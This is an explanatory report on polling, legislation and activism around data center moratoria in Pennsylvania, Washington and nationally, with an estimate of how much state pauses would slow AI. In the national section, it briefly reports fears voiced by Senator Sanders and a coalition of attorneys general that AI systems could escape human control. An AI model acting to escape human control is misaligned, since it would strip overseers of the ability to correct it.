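Opinion was much less settled a year ago. A late 2025 survey of about 2,000 Pennsylvanians found that 38 percent favored data centers in the state, 35 percent opposed them and 27 percent had no opinion, according to Philadelphia Today's *New Survey Reveals How Pennsylvanians Feel About Statewide Rise in Data Centers* (2025). In the August poll, support was five points lower and opposition was 27 points higher. The two polls differed in wording and sample, but they suggest that most of the new opponents previously had no opinion.

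In an April poll by Muhlenberg College, in eastern Pennsylvania, about 24 percent of respondents called data centers a crisis, twice the share who said so of fracking, and a little over 40 percent called them a problem, based on the comparison in the Altoona Mirror's *GOP, Dems bond over opposition to data centers*. Roughly two-thirds chose one of those two answers, but people who see a problem may prefer regulation to a pause.

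### Support for a statewide pause

The closest thing to a poll on Pennsylvania's moratorium comes from the Ohio River Valley Institute, a think tank that favors clean energy. It surveyed adults across the state in August, the week Shapiro signed his executive order. *Most Pennsylvanians Want Data Center Development Paused, Strongly Regulated, or Discouraged Altogether* (Young, 2026) reports that 65 percent opposed building data centers in the state.

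The institute also asked what the state should do. The most popular answer, at 36 percent, was to discourage development altogether, while only 4 percent wanted to encourage more. About 58 percent chose either a full moratorium or stronger regulations, in roughly equal numbers. Neither of those two answers exceeded 36 percent, so the moratorium's share must have been between 22 and 36 percent.

The institute's headline figure of 94 percent combines all three restrictive answers, so it includes people who want data centers built under better rules. But 22 to 36 percent probably understates support for a pause, because people who want to discourage data centers altogether would presumably prefer a moratorium to more construction. Adding them gives 58 to 72 percent.

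Polls elsewhere that asked directly about a pause found support within or below that range. OPB (2026) reported the Oregon result below, and WisBusiness' *Poll finds two-thirds of voters favor one-year ban on data center construction* (2026) reports a Marquette University poll in Wisconsin. The national figure comes from Milltown.

| Where | Proposal | All in favor | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
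| Oregon | Temporarily block construction of AI data centers | 66% | 77% | 51% |
| Wisconsin | Ban data center construction for one year | 67% | 83% | 53% |
| United States | Moratorium on new data centers | 49% | Not reported | Not reported |

None of these polls covered a three-year pause. Support also depends on the alternative. In July, the polling firm Morning Consult asked 2,202 registered voters about a data center that had to disclose its electricity use, pay for the electrical infrastructure it needed and go through a public review. On those terms, 58 percent would let the project proceed and 24 percent would stop it, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). Many people who favor a pause in polls might accept strict conditions instead, which is what both governors are offering.

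Pennsylvanians were divided on whether Shapiro's conditions were strict enough. In the institute's survey, 45 percent said his order struck the right balance, 40 percent said it didn't go far enough and 15 percent said it went too far. After respondents read about the remaining tax break and the limits on local influence, about 10 percentage points moved from "right balance" to "not far enough." Because the institute chose what they read, the shift is better evidence of how a campaign against the order might work than of settled opinion.

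### What Washington residents think

In November 2025, DHM Research asked 500 Washington residents whether they supported "the development of data centers in Washington state," and 55 percent did. Support for a data center in their own area was lower, with 46 percent in favor and 43 percent opposed (DHM Research, *Opinions on AI, Data Centers, and Energy in Washington State*, 2025).

The pollsters first told respondents that data centers were essential for services such as streaming and internet searches, which may have raised support for them. They also mentioned that data centers use large amounts of electricity. Residents of central and eastern Washington, where Quincy is, were the most willing to have a data center nearby. Only 3 percent of residents named data centers or AI when asked the main reason for rising energy prices.

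That was before Seattle residents learned of the five proposed data centers in April 2026, and before opposition to local data centers rose 12 points nationally between the spring and summer surveys. The same rise in Washington would put local opposition at about 55 percent. The 66 percent support for a pause in Oregon may be a better guide, but data centers use a much larger share of the electricity there. Washington's campaigners may well have majority support, but they need a new poll to show it. Ferguson's plan to charge data centers more has firmer support, since 54 percent of residents already wanted data centers to pay higher electricity rates than households and other businesses.

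### Republicans and environmentalists in Pennsylvania

Karen Feridun of the Better Path Coalition told the Altoona Mirror that she could not remember another environmental issue uniting people across the political spectrum like this. Some residents could get money or work from fracking, but few people see what they would gain from a data center.

Republican lawmakers have joined the campaign for different reasons. Senator Rosemary Brown, who co-sponsored SB 1359, wants time to update state laws and local ordinances. Senator Jarrett Coleman and Representative Jamie Walsh proposed ending the data center tax break and using the money to cut the state's gasoline tax.

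The alliance would probably have trouble agreeing on an energy policy. Garrity wanted data centers to run on Pennsylvania's natural gas, while many of the environmental groups started out fighting the gas industry. In the institute's August survey, 59 percent of respondents wanted the state to turn to efficiency and renewable energy before new gas plants, and another 24 percent wanted no new gas plants for data centers.

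Republican legislators are also divided. News From The States (2026) counted at least 30 data center bills in the 2025–26 session, including one from Republican senator Greg Rothman whose original version would have sped up permits.

The November election gave Democrats control of Pennsylvania's Senate for the first time in more than 30 years, so from January they will hold both chambers and the governor's office. Four Democratic challengers beat Republican senators, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Pennsylvanians want action in Harrisburg on data centers, pollster says* (2026). One of them, Mark Pinsley, opposes a 1.5-million-square-foot data center complex planned across the street from a high school in Lehigh County.

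This removes one obstacle to SB 1359 but does not guarantee a majority. Democrats who won Republican seats say they will make regulating data centers a priority in 2027 (Rizzo, 2026, *Data Center Outrage Swept Pennsylvania Democrats Into Office. What Comes Next?*). Many candidates of both parties also promised regulation during the campaign. Spotlight PA (2026) found that campaign materials mentioned data centers in at least 20 potentially competitive races. Some candidates in those races opposed data centers completely, but many others wanted only guardrails.

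It is also hard to know how many votes the issue changed. In July, 42 percent of Pennsylvania voters told Quinnipiac University that AI data centers were important to their choice for governor. The issue ranked tenth of 11, far behind the economy (74 percent) and the cost of living (73 percent).

### How much of the opposition is about AI?

Campaigners object to the local effects of the buildings, such as higher bills, water use, diesel exhaust, noise and lost farmland, and to secrecy, which is a complaint in the Pennsylvania MoveOn petition. They also object to what companies and governments do with the computers inside.

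Surveillance is one of the most common objections to AI. A speaker raised it at the October rally in Harrisburg, and in August Sharmin Hossain protested in Philadelphia against the spread of Flock cameras, which record license plates. She said technology companies were expanding their computing "to expand their surveillance," according to WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026). The Harrisburg organizers also prepared letters about artists' work and children. Ben Jones of 350 Seattle told Common Dreams that people in Seattle worried about losing their jobs to automation and about the power of billionaires. He said the public saw data centers as "the bridge to AI" and was unhappy with AI itself.

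Pennsylvania voters tend to share his view of AI. In the July poll, 47 percent had an unfavorable opinion of it and 22 percent a favorable one. But 74 percent opposed a data center in their community, so at least 27 percent of voters, more than a third of the opponents, opposed one without having an unfavorable opinion of AI.

The Annenberg surveys are better evidence on why opposition grew. From spring to summer, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while the share of Americans who expected AI to harm the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a difference too small to be meaningful. Frequent AI users were much less pessimistic about AI than nonusers, but they were almost as likely to oppose a data center in their area (60 percent versus 64 percent).

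The increase therefore probably came from concern about the buildings themselves, or from news coverage and protests about them. Dislike of AI may still help explain why opposition was high to begin with. In Washington, people who thought AI was good for society were more likely to support data centers.

Harvard polling suggests that many Americans care more about how a data center might affect life in their community than about electricity prices, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). Cheaper power might not win those people over.

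### The People's AI Bill of Rights

Washington's organizers took up AI before they took up data centers. Seattle DSA, 350 Seattle and Troublemakers held public forums on AI in the fall and winter before the five Seattle proposals became news, and Washington AI Resistance (WA-AIR) grew out of those forums. Its *People's AI Bill of Rights* calls the corporate race for AI "an existential threat to our communities, our jobs, and our future."

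The document, which WA-AIR launched in June on the steps of Seattle's City Hall, rests on four values:

- Fairness means that AI should benefit everyone.
- Transparency means that people should know when others use AI on them and be able to refuse.
- Privacy means freedom from constant tracking.
- Accountability means penalties for executives who release dangerous products.

The proposals include a fee to make up for tax revenue lost to automation, a ban on facial recognition in consumer goods, and civil and criminal liability for chief executives whose products harm Washington residents. Common Dreams, whose reporter belongs to WA-AIR, described these plans in detail. WA-AIR held listening sessions and hopes legislators will introduce bills in 2027.

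The document also proposes a statewide moratorium that would last until the state has laws requiring data centers to use renewable energy, protect water and rivers, and report accurately on their sustainability each year. None of these conditions concerns surveillance, jobs or the power of AI companies, so the state could meet them all and end the moratorium without regulating AI itself.

Seattle council member Debora Juarez called the city's moratorium its "position on AI and data centers," according to the Seattle Times essay. Critics can fairly object that a construction pause is a poor way to regulate software, because it also blocks data centers that have little to do with AI. An AI company could also keep selling its products in Seattle from servers elsewhere.

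Supporters have a reasonable argument for targeting data centers. Jones said people had "very few other ways to actually say, 'No.'" A city council can decide whether to allow a data center, but not whether a company releases a new AI model. Lawmakers have also done little to regulate AI directly. Juarez said that only one of the nine state bills on AI and data centers her office tracked in 2026 had passed.

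WA-AIR's members want their bills to become a model for other states, as California's vehicle emission rules did. If other states copied the bills, Washington could influence AI far more through them than by stopping data center construction.

### The case for a national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders puts more weight on AI itself than the state campaigns do. In a February 2026 statement, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he agrees that data centers strain land and water and raise electricity costs. He also predicts that AI will eliminate tens of millions of jobs, and cites experts who fear that it could become smarter than humans and escape their control. He concludes that a few billionaires should not decide these matters without public debate and democratic oversight.

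His bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez reflects these priorities. According to Brookings, it would pause data centers with a peak load above 20 MW that use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, as well as facilities that develop or run AI models at scale. Pennsylvania's SB 1359 has a similar size threshold but applies regardless of what the computers do. SB 1359 would freeze a 30 MW data center that stored hospital records on ordinary air-cooled servers, but the federal bill might allow it.

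The federal pause would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. Many members of both parties reject the pause because they fear losing the lead in AI to China. That is a serious objection to Sanders's argument about human control, because a U.S. pause would not slow AI developers in other countries. Supporters could reply that American companies build many of the most advanced systems, and that large construction sites are easier to monitor than software.

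Some officials who share the fear want a different remedy. Washington's attorney general, Nick Brown, and 25 others from both parties warned Congress that AI systems could escape human control. They asked for federal oversight and international cooperation, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *AG Brown and bipartisan coalition call on Congress to protect Americans*.

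On June 11, 2026, more than 520 organizations, including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Americans for Financial Reform, asked Congress for a national moratorium on new hyperscale data centers. The passage published in Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) begins with energy, pollution, water and prices. It then says that AI compounds these harms through lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration, but does not mention loss of control over AI.

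Washington AI Resistance's petition to state legislators contains nearly the same sentences, so both probably come from a common text. This suggests that the state campaign is partly a local branch of a national one. Food & Water Watch and its allies also launched a coalition on the day of the letter to share resources with state and local campaigns.

### Would a pause in two states slow AI?

Nobody appears to have published Washington and Pennsylvania's share of planned US data center capacity, but investment figures give a rough idea. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports about $2.3 trillion of projects planned or under way nationally. In Pennsylvania, the Amazon, QTS and CoreWeave projects total $51 billion, and a complex near Carlisle would add $15 billion, according to the newspaper's *Poll* (2026). In Washington, Amazon's Walla Walla campus and the Cle Elum project total about $5 billion.

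That makes $71 billion, or about 3 percent of the national total. This figure leaves out many smaller or less certain proposals, including the huge requests for power in Klickitat County. Even if the true amount were three times as high, the two states would have less than a tenth of the planned national investment.

Suppose developers would otherwise finish all the national projects at a steady pace over five years. Permanently losing 3 percent of them would put the country about two months behind, and losing 9 percent would put it five to six months behind. A three-year pause would probably have a smaller effect, because some developers would wait it out and others would build elsewhere.

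Both sides of the debate expect some data center projects to move. The AI Now Institute's warning about city pauses applies to states too, and Brookings expects demand for computing power to continue regardless. But a company that gives up a site with a power connection may have to wait years for another, so the delay could be longer than the states' share of investment suggests.

Pauses in many states could have a larger effect. At least 15 states have considered one. If all of them adopted a pause, and each had 1.5 percent of planned investment, about the average for Washington and Pennsylvania, the pauses would cover about 23 percent. The Annenberg Public Policy Center writes that Texas and New York have paused permits for large data centers. Texas is one of the country's largest markets, so a broad and lasting halt there would probably matter more to AI companies than one in Washington.

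Jones argued in The Guardian's *Seattle, home to Amazon and Microsoft, poised to pass moratorium* that a pause could also work if investors lose confidence in AI during the delay, because companies may then never build the projects. That could permanently spare a neighborhood a data center, but it would be the loss of investment that slowed AI.

Slowing AI would also have effects that many opponents of data centers would regret. In the Annenberg survey, 57 percent of Americans expected AI to help medical research, the only one of 13 areas where more people expected benefits than harm.
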